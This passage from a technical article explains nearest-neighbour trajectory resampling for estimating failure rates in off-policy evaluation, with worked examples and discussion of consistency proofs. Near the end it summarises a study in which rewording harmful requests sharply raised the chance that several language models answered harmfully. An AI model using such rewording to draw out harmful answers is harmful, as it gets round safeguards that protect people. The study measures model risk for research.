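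Giegrich and colleagues also found that the average distance between the required state and its match fell as the paths went on. They think this may be because nearest-neighbour matching favours central states, where records are plentiful. If so, resampled paths would drift towards ordinary conditions, and the method would underestimate the rate of failures that happen only in unusual ones. An analyst can look for problems by recording the distance at every join, especially in paths that fail or nearly fail.

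### Reading off a failure rate

When the quantity wanted is a failure rate, the average over all the paths is simply a proportion:

p̂ = number of resampled paths that fail / total number of resampled paths

Fonteneau and colleagues use this calculation in a test for risky policies. They reject a policy if too large a share of its artificial trajectories have a total reward below a chosen limit.

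The estimate has two sources of random error. The first is the random choices made while building the paths, and the analyst can make this error as small as desired by building more paths. The second is the log itself, and building more paths does not reduce the error that comes from it.

Suppose the shop has only 30,000 logged cases. Fifteen are immediate refunds on disputed claims, and three of those failed. The shop sets K to 15, so that the neighbours of such a refund are exactly those 15 records, and builds a million artificial cases. About 5,000 of these are immediate refunds on disputed claims and about 1,000 are failures, so the estimated failure rate is 0.001. If the shop treats the 1,000 failures as independent, it will calculate a relative error of about 3 per cent.

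The 1,000 failures are copies of three logged ones, each repeated about 333 times. If one more of the 15 refunds had failed, the estimate would have been a third higher. With 15 refunds that each fail with probability 0.2, the relative error due to the log is √(0.8/(0.2 × 15)), or 52 per cent. The large number of possible paths can hide this problem. In the market simulation, a single starting state could lead to 20⁶⁰ paths, or about 10⁷⁸, all made from the same few million transitions.

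The shop can measure the whole error by drawing 30,000 cases from its log at random with replacement, rebuilding the paths from those cases, and repeating this many times. The spread of the estimates reflects the small number of logged failures. About 5 per cent of the redrawn logs will contain no failures and give an estimate of zero.

The choice of K can also bias the estimate. If the shop set K to 30, each refund on a disputed claim would have 15 correct neighbours and 15 from other situations, where nothing fails. Only 3 of the 30 neighbours would be failures, so the estimate would fall to 0.0005. When failures are rare, a K that is too large usually makes the estimate too low, because most of the extra neighbours are safe.

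### Failures that no single log contains

Joining steps from different trajectories can produce a failure that no logged trajectory contains. This gives resampling a large advantage when a failure requires several uncommon events, each of which appears separately in the log.

Suppose the old agent sends three messages in each chat, and each message has a 0.02 probability of containing a generous offer. The customer accepts each offer with probability 0.5, and a chat fails if the customer accepts three offers. The old agent's failure rate is therefore 0.01³, or one in a million. The new agent makes the offer with probability 0.2 in each message, so its failure rate is 0.1³, or one in a thousand.

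A log of 10,000 chats has about a 1 per cent chance of containing a failure, so importance weighting gives an estimate of zero 99 per cent of the time. If there is a failure, its weight is 10³ = 1,000 and the estimate is 0.1, a hundred times too high. But the log also contains about 600 generous offers, from which we can estimate the acceptance rate with a relative error of about 4 per cent. If resampling draws on all 600, the relative error in the estimated failure rate is about three times as large, or 12 per cent.

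Nearest-neighbour resampling, like state-action ratios, works only if the state records everything from the past that affects what happens next. If customers who have already accepted two offers are more likely to accept a third, the third step of a failing path must come from a chat where the customer had already accepted two. The log has about one such chat, and it probably doesn't contain a third offer.

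Importance weighting can also use joined trajectories. In *Stitched Trajectories for Off-Policy Learning*, Sussex, Gottesman and colleagues take two logged trajectories that pass through the same discrete state. One followed the target policy until that state and then departed from it, while the other departed earlier. Swapping the parts from that state onwards can produce a trajectory that follows the target policy throughout. They reduce its importance weight to allow for the extra way it could have arisen. If the old policy chose the target policy's action in the shared state half the time, they divide the weight by 1.5.

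They prove that stitching keeps plain importance weighting unbiased and never increases its variance, as long as what happens after the shared state does not depend on how the trajectory reached it. In three small grid worlds, stitching reduced the mean squared error of plain, self-normalised and doubly robust estimators. The method needs propensities, which nearest-neighbour resampling does not, and they had to choose the shared states by hand.

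More recent methods build trajectories in other ways. *Off-policy evaluation for tabular reinforcement learning with synthetic trajectories* (2024) covers problems with finite sets of states and actions. It samples from the logs with replacement and reports lower errors than importance weighting and doubly robust methods. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) stitches trajectories together with a diffusion model, a type of neural network that generates new data. A generative model can produce failures that are not in the logs, but an analyst would need other evidence to show that those failures could happen and how often.

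Nearest-neighbour resampling can't produce a single-step failure unless the log contains an example of one. Fonteneau and colleagues demonstrate the danger with a simulated robot that must reach a goal on the far side of a puddle and loses heavily if it enters the water. They deleted the steps with heavy losses from the log and used the rest to compute a policy with fitted Q iteration, a method that fills gaps using nearby records. The policy took the robot through the puddle. A more cautious method, which assumed the worst outcome consistent with the nearby records and a limit on how fast outcomes can change, still led the robot around it. Nearest-neighbour resampling also fills gaps from nearby records, so with the same log it would have rated the route through the puddle as safe.

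## When nearest-neighbour resampling is consistent

Nearest-neighbour resampling fills gaps in the logs with nearby records. Its estimate converges to the truth only if those gaps close as the logs grow and nearby records have almost the same consequences as the exact state and action would. Giegrich and colleagues made this precise in a theorem about average total reward.

### The theorem and its assumptions

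Let V be the target policy's true average total reward. Let V̂ be the estimate from n logged trajectories, with K neighbours at each step and m resampled paths. Under the assumptions below,

E[(V̂ − V)²] → 0 as n → ∞, if K → ∞, m → ∞ and K/n → 0

The mean squared error goes to zero if the number of neighbours, K, and the number of paths both grow without limit, while K as a share of the n logged trajectories shrinks to zero. Setting K to the square root of n would satisfy both conditions on K, giving 100 neighbours for 10,000 trajectories and 1,000 for a million.

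Some of the assumptions are part of how Giegrich and colleagues set up the problem, and others belong to the theorem itself:

- The state is *Markov*, meaning that it contains everything from the past that affects what happens next.
- The target policy always takes the same action in a given state s, written u(s).
- The logging policy stays the same from the first logged trajectory to the last.
- The next state is a function of the current state, the action and random noise, and the noise at each step is independent of everything before it.
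- These functions are *equicontinuous*: with the same noise, a small enough change in the state and action changes the next state only slightly, whatever the noise is.
- The reward is a continuous and bounded function.
- There are no ties, so two logged records are at exactly the same distance from the required state and action only with probability zero.
- The logs have coverage of the pair (s, u(s)) for the states that the target policy reaches.

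The proof also needs the reward to be uniformly continuous, which follows automatically if the states and actions lie in a closed and bounded region. It treats the next state as a continuous function of the current one after substituting the action u(s), so in effect the target policy must not jump between very different actions. The theorem does not apply directly to a variable that jumps from 0 to 1 when a failure happens, because that variable isn't continuous.

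### What goes wrong without them

With K = 1 and a single starting state, every path is the same. In the store-credit example, all paths from a score of 9 would use steps A1, B2 and C3 and cost £20, so the estimated failure rate would be 100 per cent. A larger log would provide closer matches, but the paths would still be identical and the estimate would still be either 0 or 100 per cent, which is no better than observing one real chat.

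If K is a fixed share of the log, the neighbourhoods do not shrink as the log grows. Suppose the refund shop sets K to 1 per cent of its logged cases. In a log of 100,000 cases, an immediate refund on a disputed claim then has 1,000 neighbours. Only 50 of these are the right kind of case, and 10 of them failed. The estimated failure probability is 10/1,000, or 0.01, instead of 10/50, or 0.2, so the estimate of p is 5 per cent of the true value. With ten million cases, 5,000 of the 100,000 neighbours would be the right kind, and the estimate would still be 5 per cent of the true value.

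The assumption that noise is independent across steps matters when a failure needs several things to go wrong. Suppose a vehicle crashes if a sensor misreads two steps in a row, and each reading has a 0.01 probability of being wrong. If the misreadings are independent, the failure rate is 0.0001. If they come from a lens that stays dirty for the whole trajectory, the rate is 0.01, but resampling would usually take the two readings from different trajectories and still give an estimate near 0.0001, a hundred times too low. If the old policy was prone to the same failure, the analyst could detect this error by resampling the old policy and comparing the estimate with its actual failure rate.

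Ties can bias the estimate if the rule for breaking them is related to the outcome. Suppose the shop sorts its log so that successful refunds come first, and its software breaks ties by position in the file. With K = 15, the software would pick 15 of the 40 successful refunds every time and estimate a failure rate of zero. Picking at random among tied records avoids this. Collins, Kumari and Pestov (2020), in *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension*, warn that the tie-breaking rule can affect whether nearest-neighbour methods are consistent. They also construct spaces in which ties occur everywhere even though no data points repeat.

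### Why the estimate converges

In outline, the proof has three steps. The first shows that the neighbours get closer to the required state and action as the number of logged trajectories, n, grows. For any radius around that state and action, coverage means that a logged trajectory has some positive probability, q, of containing a record within the radius. About qn trajectories will therefore have one, so all K neighbours lie within the radius once K is below that number. This eventually happens however small q is, because K/n goes to zero. Collins and colleagues give the general form of this argument, which they call the Cover–Hart lemma.

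The next step is to show that the average of the neighbours' outcomes converges to the right value. This average has two sources of error. The neighbours are not exactly at the required point, but by continuity this error vanishes as they get closer to it. Their outcomes are also random, and this error vanishes as K grows. K therefore has to grow, but more slowly than n, so that the neighbours still get closer.

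Finally, the errors must remain small when the steps are joined. Suppose each matched record is 0.01 away from the required state and action, and each step multiplies a difference by at most L. After 20 steps, a resampled path could differ from a real one with the same noise by up to 0.2 if L = 1, or about 100 if L = 1.5. Both bounds are proportional to the matching distance, so they shrink to zero as the log grows. The theorem fixes the horizon as the log grows, and a long horizon in an unstable system could require a very large log. Building more paths then removes the remaining error from the random choices made during resampling.

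### Why whole trajectories are harder than separate transitions

In ordinary regression, each record is an independent pair of a location and an outcome, so we can hold all the locations fixed and still treat the outcomes as independent random draws. We can't do this with a logged trajectory, because the outcome of one step is the location of the next. For example, if we know that the second step of chat A started from an annoyance score of 7, we also know how the customer reacted to the first step.

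A resampled path creates a further dependence, because each new state is an outcome copied from the same log that supplies the next match. After using A1, the path is at a score of exactly 7, where A2 began. If the new agent's action there resembles the old one's, the path will tend to keep following chat A. The required state then depends on the records, whereas the usual proofs assume that it is independent of them.

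To deal with this, Giegrich and colleagues compare the log with altered data sets in which they replace logged trajectories. Simple arithmetic suggests why these replacements need not matter much when K is large. A trajectory of T steps can supply at most T of the K neighbours, so replacing it changes an average of outcomes between 0 and 1 by at most T/K. For 20 steps, this limit is 0.02 with 1,000 neighbours. With 10 neighbours it is 2, which is uninformative because the average cannot change by more than 1.

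### Stone's theorem and the role of continuity

Giegrich and colleagues built their result on Charles Stone's 1977 theorem, which concerns a single prediction from independent records in a finite-dimensional space. If K grows without limit and K/n goes to zero, the average outcome of the K nearest neighbours converges to the true expected outcome. Collins and colleagues give a full proof for outcomes of 0 or 1, and *Causal nearest neighbor rules for optimal treatment regimes* (2017) covers numerical outcomes.

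Stone's theorem holds even if the expected outcome is discontinuous at every point, as long as the *queries* (the new points at which we want predictions) come from the same distribution as the logged records.

The proof first uses Luzin's theorem to find a set of points on which the expected outcome is continuous and which leaves out only a small probability, ε. Neighbours inside this set cause no difficulty. To bound the number outside it, the proof swaps the query with one of the records. Both come from the same distribution, so the swap changes no probabilities, and we can count how often a point outside the set is a neighbour of another point.

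In one dimension, a point can be among the K nearest neighbours of at most K records on its left and K on its right. Points outside the set therefore make up at most 2ε of the neighbours on average. If ε is 0.001, this is at most 0.2 per cent, and the proof can use any positive ε, however small. In more dimensions, the factor of 2 becomes a larger constant that depends only on the number of dimensions.

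No such constant exists in infinitely many dimensions. Collins and colleagues describe an example by Preiss in which points with outcome 1 have positive probability, but points with outcome 0 overwhelmingly outnumber them in every small neighbourhood, so the nearest-neighbour prediction converges to 0 everywhere. If 1 meant failure, the method would classify every failing state as safe, however long the log.

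The swap is also impossible when a deterministic target policy acts in a continuous action space. *k-Nearest Neighbour Classification of Datasets with a Family of Distances* (2015) gives a form of one of Stone's conditions that requires the expected share of neighbours in any set to be at most a fixed multiple of the probability that a query falls in that set, plus an amount that shrinks to zero as the log grows. Suppose an infusion pump's old policy drew its dose at random from 0 to 100 ml, and the new policy always gives exactly 50 ml. The condition fails for the set of doses other than 50 ml, because with probability one every neighbour falls in that set and no query does.

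Identification then depends on continuity. Imagine one world in which a dose of exactly 50 ml is as safe as 49.9 or 50.1 ml, and another in which exactly 50 ml is always fatal but every other dose has the same effect as in the first. The old policy gives exactly 50 ml with probability zero, so its logs would look the same in both worlds. We rule out the second world by assuming continuity, because we believe bodies don't respond to doses that way.

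For a single decision, continuity is unnecessary if the target policy's importance weights are bounded. Suppose the new pump policy draws its dose from the range 45 to 55 ml, where its density is ten times the old policy's. Its average prediction error is then at most ten times the average error under the old policy. The error under the old policy goes to zero by Stone's theorem, so the error under the new policy does too. However, importance weighting would also be consistent in this case, and resampling still relies on continuity in the cases that importance weighting can't handle.

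### Coverage measured by distance

In a continuous space, coverage requires only that records can occur arbitrarily close to the state and action needed. Coverage doesn't limit how quickly records become scarce as the distance shrinks.

Statisticians measure this by comparing the probabilities that two distributions give the same small ball. The old pump policy has a 2 per cent chance of giving a dose within 1 ml of 50 and a 0.2 per cent chance of giving one within 0.1 ml. The new policy's chance is 100 per cent in both cases. The ratio of the new policy's chance to the old one's is therefore 50 for the larger ball and 500 for the smaller one, so it grows in proportion to 1/r, where r is the radius. The power of 1/r is called the *transfer exponent*, which *Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports and Covariate Shift Transfer* (2026) traces to Kpotufe and Martinet. If the new policy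 fixed three continuous settings exactly instead of one, the ratio would grow in proportion to 1/r³ and close matches would be much scarcer.

Coverage can hold everywhere even when the logs contain very little data where failures happen. Suppose a machine's temperature above normal follows an exponential distribution, with a mean of 1 degree under the logging policy and 2 degrees under the target policy. Failures happen only above 14 degrees. The target policy exceeds this level with probability 0.0009, but a million logged readings contain, on average, fewer than one above it. With K = 10, a path that reaches 14 degrees would copy most of its outcomes from readings between about 11.5 and 14 degrees, where no failures happen.

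*Nearest-Neighbour Matching on Unbounded Supports* gives convergence rates even when the target distribution has a heavier tail than the logged one, as it does here. But those rates apply to matching individual records, not to joined trajectories.

*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a method that adapts to thin coverage by choosing the number of neighbours, K, separately at each point from an estimate of the data density there. In the earlier log of 30,000 refund cases, it could use a thousand neighbours for an ordinary claim and no more than 15 for an immediate refund on a disputed one. The method can also add neighbours from a second data set drawn from the target distribution, so a shop that had run a small trial could include those records. This result is also for one-step prediction.

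### Logging policies that change

Many organisations revise their policies as they learn, so the assumption of a fixed logging policy often fails. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (Madhow, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) gives results for logs in which the policy generating each trajectory may depend on all the earlier trajectories, provided the numbers of states and actions are finite. The paper's estimator builds a model from the observed frequencies and gives the same answer as resampling infinitely many paths with every exact match as a neighbour.

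An adaptive policy can affect how often each action appears in the log, but not what happens after the action. Madhow and colleagues therefore imagine a tape for each state-action pair, with the outcomes already printed on it in random order. The policy determines only how many outcomes are read from each tape.

Coverage on average is not enough. Suppose the shop's manager tosses a coin before the first case and, if it lands tails, permanently forbids immediate refunds on disputed claims. Before the toss, the expected number of these refunds in 100,000 cases is 25, but there is a one-half chance that the log will never contain any, however long it grows. Madhow and colleagues prove that for any estimator, some problem with positive expected coverage makes the error exceed 0.5 more than a quarter of the time, with rewards between −1 and 1 at each step. They therefore assume that, with high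 probability, every state-action pair makes up at least some fixed share of the log.

Their work also provides something that the nearest-neighbour theorem does not, a limit on the error for a log of a given size. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, its main part adds up the following quantity over all steps, states and actions:

(probability that the target policy reaches the state and takes the action) × √(variance of what follows / number of logged examples)

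For the refund shop, this gives 0.005 × √(0.16/50) = 0.00028, or 28 per cent of p, which agrees with the earlier calculation. But the full limit has another term, proportional to the number of states divided by the number of examples of the rarest pair. Here this term is at least 2/50 = 0.04, forty times the true failure rate. It shrinks faster than the main term as the log grows, but the shop would have to log about 40 million cases before it fell to a tenth of p.

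### The effect of dimension

Giegrich and colleagues do not prove how fast their estimate converges. The distance to the neighbours gives some idea, and it depends heavily on d, the number of dimensions of the state and action together. If n records are spread evenly over a region of width 1 in every dimension, a neighbourhood of radius r contains roughly n × r^d of them. Setting this equal to K gives

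r ≈ (K/n)^(1/d)

| Dimensions (d) | Radius with K = 10 and n = 1,000,000 | Records needed for a radius of 0.1 with K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1 million |
| 10 | 0.3 | 100 billion |
| 20 | 0.6 | 10²¹ |

With ten dimensions and a million records, the ten nearest neighbours can be almost a third of the way across the range. Suppose the failure probability is 0.2 at the exact state and action required and falls steadily to zero at a distance of 0.1. Even though the failure probability is continuous and the logs have coverage, the estimate would almost always be zero, because fewer than one in a thousand logs of this size would contain any record within that distance.

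*Transfer Learning under Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the well-known best possible rate for predicting outcomes when the queries and the data share a distribution. The mean squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2β/(2β+d)), where n is the number of data points, d is their dimension and β measures how smooth the expected outcome is. If β = 1, the expected outcome changes at most in proportion to distance, and halving the typical error requires 2^(d+2) times as much data. That is 8 times as much in one dimension and 4,096 times in ten, compared with 4 times for a direct trial.

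Errors at different points partly cancel when we average over many states, so an estimate of average reward may do better than this. In the experiments by Giegrich and colleagues, the standard deviation falls steadily, which fits this. But standard deviation does not include the bias from distant neighbours, the part of the error that high dimension increases most.

A rule borrowed from regression theory makes K proportional to n^(2/(d+2)), where n is the number of records and d is the number of dimensions. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a million records give a K of about 250 in three dimensions and 10 in ten. A small K is a problem when failures are rare, because a small group of records will usually contain none.

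### What consistency means for a small failure rate

The shop can't tell from an estimator's consistency whether 100,000 cases are enough. For example, an estimator could return zero for any log with fewer than a trillion trajectories and use nearest-neighbour resampling otherwise. It would be consistent under the same assumptions as resampling, but useless for any log collected so far.

If the mean squared error goes to zero as the log grows, the error eventually becomes small relative to any fixed p above zero, but how large the log must be depends on p. Suppose every case starts in the same state, and the target policy's action there fails with probability 0.001. Ten neighbours will include no failures in 99 per cent of logs, even if they match that state and action perfectly. For the neighbours to include 100 failures on average, K must be 100,000, which is also the number of cases a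 direct trial would need for a relative error of 10 per cent. The log would have to be many times larger than that, because K must be a small share of it. When cases start in many different states, each can have fewer neighbours, because the estimate combines failures from all of them.

The inequalities used in consistency proofs can greatly overstate how many neighbours are needed. Collins and colleagues bound the chance that the average of K outcomes is wrong by more than ε, apart from the error due to distance, by 2e^(−2ε²K). To estimate a failure probability of 0.001 to within 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, this bound requires about 184 million neighbours, while a direct trial would need about 384,000 cases. The bound requires more because it allows for the variance of an outcome that happens half the time, which is much higher than the variance of a rare failure. This doesn't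 affect a consistency proof, because K can grow without limit.

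## Whether continuity holds for discrete actions and failure events

The consistency theorem for nearest-neighbour resampling assumes that a small change in the state or action has only a small effect. This is reasonable for a pump that can give any dose. But the refund agent picks from a short list of actions, its cases either fail or don't, and a single word in the messages it reads can matter. Continuity holds for some of these features but doesn't help the analyst, and it fails for others.

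### Actions that are either the same or different

Suppose the agent can refund immediately, ask for evidence, offer store credit or refuse. These actions have no natural order, so the simplest distance between two of them, called the *discrete metric*, is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they are different.

Under the discrete metric, every function of the action is continuous. Continuity requires that for any positive tolerance, there is a radius around each action within which the function changes by less than that tolerance. A radius of 0.5 around any action contains only that action, so the change is zero. The failure probability would therefore be continuous even if immediate refunds always failed and the other three actions never did.

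The continuity assumption therefore holds automatically, but it doesn't help the analyst. Records of 49.9 ml doses help estimate what happens at 50 ml, but under the discrete metric, records of requests for evidence don't help estimate what happens after an immediate refund. So each action needs its own records wherever the target policy might take it.

*Combining Parametric and Nonparametric Models for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Gottesman, Liu and colleagues, 2019) matches actions exactly, copying the transition from the nearest logged state in which the logging policy took the required action. In one test, an agent crosses a map by moving up, down, left or right while a wind pushes it off course. The target policy needs 40 steps on average. Exact matching worked while the two policies took similar routes, but the simulated agent got stuck where the routes diverged, so the estimated number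 of steps was infinite. A fitted model that ignored the wind estimated 18 steps. Using exact matching where the logs had suitable records and the fitted model elsewhere gave an estimate of 31.

The effect on the estimated failure rate would depend on how the analyst defines failure. Exact matching would estimate a rate of 100 per cent if failure meant never reaching the goal, but zero if it meant hitting an obstacle beyond the point where the agent got stuck.

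The analyst can also combine the two kinds of distance by adding a penalty to the distance between states whenever the actions differ. In a finite log, the estimate depends on the size of this penalty. Suppose disputed claims have fraud scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an immediate refund fails with probability 0.2 whatever the score. The log has 1,000 disputed claims, 50 of them with immediate refunds, and K is 10. With a penalty of 0.01, only one or two of the ten nearest records will be immediate refunds, because the slower action is 19 times as common. The estimated failure probability is then about 0.03. With a penalty above 1, all ten will be immediate refunds, because every immediate refund is closer than any other record. The smaller penalty would have the same effect in a log twenty times as long, where the ten nearest immediate refunds would usually be within 0.01 of the claim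 being matched.

If every action has a positive propensity, the logs will eventually contain exact matches, so continuity in the action is unnecessary. For a single decision, if no propensity is below some fixed positive minimum, the importance weights are bounded, so continuity in the state is unnecessary too.

### False neighbours from numbered actions

Software often stores actions as numbers. Suppose the shop codes refusing as 1, asking for evidence as 2, and refunding immediately as 4. The new agent can also make a partial refund, coded as 3, which the old agent never did.

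If the analyst treats the codes as quantities, a partial refund is equally close to a request for evidence and an immediate refund. In the logs, 95 per cent of disputed claims got a request for evidence and 5 per cent got an immediate refund, so the estimated failure probability of a partial refund is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. If the shop had coded partial refunds as 5, their nearest neighbours would all be immediate refunds and the estimate would be 0.2. The two estimates differ by a factor of twenty, and there is no evidence for either. With the discrete metric, every record would be at least 1 away, which would alert the analyst that nothing matched.

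When the logs have coverage, the false neighbours disappear as the log grows, because different codes are at least 1 apart and eventually all K nearest neighbours have the right action. Numbering the actions therefore doesn't contradict the consistency theorem, but it can ruin an estimate from a finite log. It is harmless if the numbers have a real meaning, such as refunds of £5, £10 and £15.

In their bin-packing experiment, Giegrich and colleagues coded opening a new bin as 0 and using an existing bin as its current fill level. Under this coding, opening a new bin is most similar to using a nearly empty one. They avoided this problem by comparing the bins' contents after each action.

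For example, suppose one record starts with bins filled to 5 and 6, and an item of size 4 goes into the first bin. Another starts with two bins filled to 6, and an item of size 3 goes into one of them. Both end with bins filled to 9 and 6, so the distance between the records is zero even though the states, items and action codes all differ. Matching them is correct for predicting the next item, but not for predicting the immediate reward, which is 4 in the first record and 3 in the second.

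Finite sets of states and actions also produce many ties, which the theorem assumes never happen. Giegrich and colleagues say a tie-breaking rule can usually replace this assumption, but they leave that case out of the proof, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover their bin-packing experiment. In that experiment, 5 neighbours worked best for smaller logs and 7 for 10,000 trajectories, for which the rule from their other experiments would have given 10. They suggest the discrete spaces may explain the difference.

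### Target policies that jump

Suppose the new agent refunds immediately if the fraud score is below 0.6 and asks for evidence otherwise. Scores of 0.599 and 0.601 lead to different actions, so the policy jumps at 0.6. Any deterministic policy with discrete actions must jump somewhere if its states form a connected range, unless it always takes the same action. It must switch somewhere between any two states where it acts differently, and there are no intermediate actions to make the change gradual.

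Such jumps matter because the consistency proof by Giegrich and colleagues in effect assumes there are none. This is an interpretation of their proof, since they don't list it as an assumption.

At each join, the logged state and action differ slightly from the required ones. According to the proof in the paper's appendix, the trajectories from these two starting points stay close through the remaining steps if they share the same noise, because the transitions are equicontinuous. But each remaining step includes the target policy's choice of action. If the two trajectories fall on opposite sides of a threshold, the policy takes different actions and they may no longer stay close. The problem doesn't arise at the last join, because no choices follow it, so single decisions are unaffected.

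A version of the earlier pump example shows why this matters. The new policy always gives exactly 50 ml. An hour later, the pump measures the drug's level in the blood, which we'll assume equals the dose, and gives a second drug only if the level is above 50, so it never gives the second drug. The old policy chose doses uniformly at random from 0 to 100 ml and tossed a coin to decide whether to give the second drug.

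A resampled path copies the result of a logged dose close to 50 ml, such as 49.98 or 50.03. About half of these doses are above 50, so about half the paths include the second drug. With a longer log, the copied doses are closer to 50 but still fall on both sides of it, so the estimated share of patients who get the second drug stays near 50 per cent. The true share is zero. The example can meet all the theorem's stated conditions, so the theorem needs another condition.

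The share of paths close enough to a threshold to take the wrong action shrinks to zero as the log grows if the target policy's states have zero probability of landing exactly on the threshold. This would hold if the blood level also varied randomly between patients, because few paths would then be very close to 50. In a finite log, the share may still be large compared with the failure rate. If 1 per cent of paths come within the matching distance of a threshold, up to 1 per cent can take the wrong action, which is ten times a failure rate of 0.1 per cent.

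### Failures that begin at a boundary

Some failures are random even when we know the state and action. An immediate refund on a disputed claim fails one time in five, and this probability may well change gradually with the fraud score. The average outcome is then continuous, although each individual outcome is 0 or 1. (The theorem still doesn't apply word for word, because it requires the random part of the reward to have the same distribution in every state. For an outcome of 0 or 1, that distribution changes with the failure probability.)

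Other failures happen when a quantity crosses a limit, such as a machine's temperature passing 14 degrees above normal. The failure probability is then a step function, equal to 0 on one side of the limit and 1 on the other. Giegrich and colleagues note that their result extends to continuous functions of a whole path, such as its highest temperature. Whether that temperature passes the limit is not a continuous function of the path, so this extension does not cover it.

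The estimate can still converge if the target policy lands exactly on the boundary with probability zero. To show this, we replace the step with two continuous ramps. One rises from 0 to 1 between 13.9 and 14 degrees, so it is never below the step. The other rises from 0 to 1 between 14 and 14.1 degrees, so it is never above the step. The share of resampled paths that fail must therefore lie between the averages of the two ramps:

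average of lower ramp ≤ p̂ ≤ average of upper ramp

Under the theorem's conditions, both averages converge to their true values, which differ by at most the probability that the highest temperature is between 13.9 and 14.1 degrees. We can make this difference as small as we like by making the ramps steeper, so p̂ must converge to p.

This argument fails for a policy that deliberately operates at a limit. Suppose the shop defines failure as giving a customer more than £18 of credit. The new agent gives exactly £18 to one customer in ten and less to everyone else, so it never fails. If resampling copies logged amounts slightly above or below £18, about half of the customers who get £18 will appear to get too much, and the estimated failure rate will be about 5 per cent.

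Even when the boundary has probability zero, resampling from a finite log blurs it. Suppose the log contains 10,000 states spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a state fails if it is above 0.999. About ten logged states fail. With K = 100, the states 0.995 and 0.9995 have the same nearest neighbours, the 100 records between about 0.99 and 1. These include all ten failures, so the estimated failure probability is 10 per cent for both the safe state 0.995 and the failing state 0.9995.

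| State | True failure probability | Estimate, K = 100 | Estimate, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.990 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.995 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.998 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.9995 | 100% | 10% | 100% |

With K = 100, a policy that keeps the state at 0.995 and never fails gets the same estimate as one that keeps it at 0.9995 and always fails. A log of 100,000 states would correct these four estimates without changing K, because 100 neighbours would then span only a thousandth of the range.

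Averaging over many states does not cancel these errors, though it often cancels errors in an average reward. If the target policy visited all states evenly, the true failure rate would be 0.001, but the estimate with K = 100 would average about 0.00055. Resampling uses a logged state near the top of the range less often than one in the middle, because the middle state has required states on both sides and the top one has few above it. Failures that happen only at extreme temperatures or doses are therefore especially easy to underestimate.

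A smaller K helps here because each state either always fails or never does. If outcomes are random, a small K makes the estimate noisy. When the analyst knows the boundary, it is best to apply it to the state the path reaches instead of copying the neighbours' failure labels. This gives the right answer at all four states in the table. If the boundary is unknown, such as the amount of money that tempts a customer to commit fraud, the analyst has to rely on the labels.

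### Distances between texts

Text is a particularly difficult kind of state. "The customer has not returned the item" and "The customer has now returned the item" differ by one letter, but an immediate refund is probably wrong in the first case and right in the second. Changing one digit of an account number can send the money to a stranger.

If the distance between two texts is the number of characters that must change to turn one into the other, different texts are at least 1 apart. Every function of the text is then continuous, as is every function of a discrete action. The analyst therefore can't use continuity to judge whether the nearest logged message is close enough, and needs a limit on how much the failure probability can change over the distances that occur in the log.

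The usual alternative is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This brings "Please refund me" closer to "I'd like my money back", although the two share few words. It can also bring the two sentences about the returned item close together, because they have the same subject and nearly the same words. If an embedding gives two texts the same numbers but one is much more likely to lead to failure, resampling can't distinguish them, however much data there is.

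*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that requests with similar meanings can have very different probabilities of failure. The researchers had Grok-3, a language model made by xAI, rewrite each of 309 harmful requests from a safety benchmark 25 times, without trying to make the requests more likely to succeed. They found that the rewrites generally kept the original meaning. They then used importance weighting to estimate the probability that various models would give a harmful answer, and found that rewriting a request could change this probability by several orders of magnitude.

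For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they give these estimates:

| Model | Original request | Most harmful of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00000093 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00000013 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 |

For Phi-4, the most harmful rewrite used almost the same words as the original request, asking how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread". Its estimated probability was about 200,000 times that of the original.

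The table includes only the most extreme rewrites, so it doesn't show what a typical rewrite does. Picking the highest of 25 estimates also favours overestimates, and very small probabilities are hard to estimate, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But Angell and colleagues also sampled answers in the ordinary way for the rewrites with the highest estimates, and harmful answers appeared after fewer attempts. A probability as high as 0.19 is easy to check this way.

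In off-policy evaluation terms, the request is the state, the answer is the action and the model is the policy. The experiment therefore shows that a language model's choices can change sharply between states with similar meanings, but not that the same answer would have different consequences in those states. This sensitivity does little harm for a single decision, because the analyst can run the target policy on the exact logged request. In a longer interaction, a resampled path may reach a message worded slightly differently from the one a real customer would have sent, and the target policy may respond very differently. A policy that jumps at a threshold causes the same problem, but here the thresholds are unknown.

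### Learned distances

Giegrich and colleagues used straight-line distance in their experiments, but they call the choice of distance an engineering decision and suggest that a learned one might improve the results. Under a learned distance, two state-action pairs are close if they lead to similar outcomes, even if the pairs themselves look different.

Ideally, the distance between two state-action pairs would be the difference between their failure probabilities plus the difference between their distributions of next states. The failure probability would then be continuous by construction, because two pairs could never differ in failure probability by more than the distance between them. But calculating this distance requires the failure probabilities the analyst is trying to estimate, so in practice a model has to learn an approximation from the logs.

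Learning a distance from data is difficult when failures are rare. A model trained mainly to predict ordinary outcomes, such as the customer's next message, may ignore a detail that matters only for fraud. A model trained on the failures themselves may overfit. If ten of 50 immediate refunds failed and each record has hundreds of features, some feature will probably separate the failures from the successes almost perfectly by chance. The analyst should therefore test the distance on records that were not used to train the model.

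For text, a more cautious method is to extract the details that could reverse an outcome and require them to match exactly. The shop could require exact matches on whether the claim is disputed, whether the customer has returned the item and whether the payment goes to the original account, and use an embedding for everything else. This leaves fewer matches. If three further yes-or-no details divide the 50 immediate refunds on disputed claims evenly, each combination has about six refunds and one failure.

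### Testing continuity on the logs

We can't prove or disprove strict continuity from a finite log, because we can always draw both a continuous curve and one with jumps through the same points. But we can test whether records a given distance apart tend to have the same outcome.

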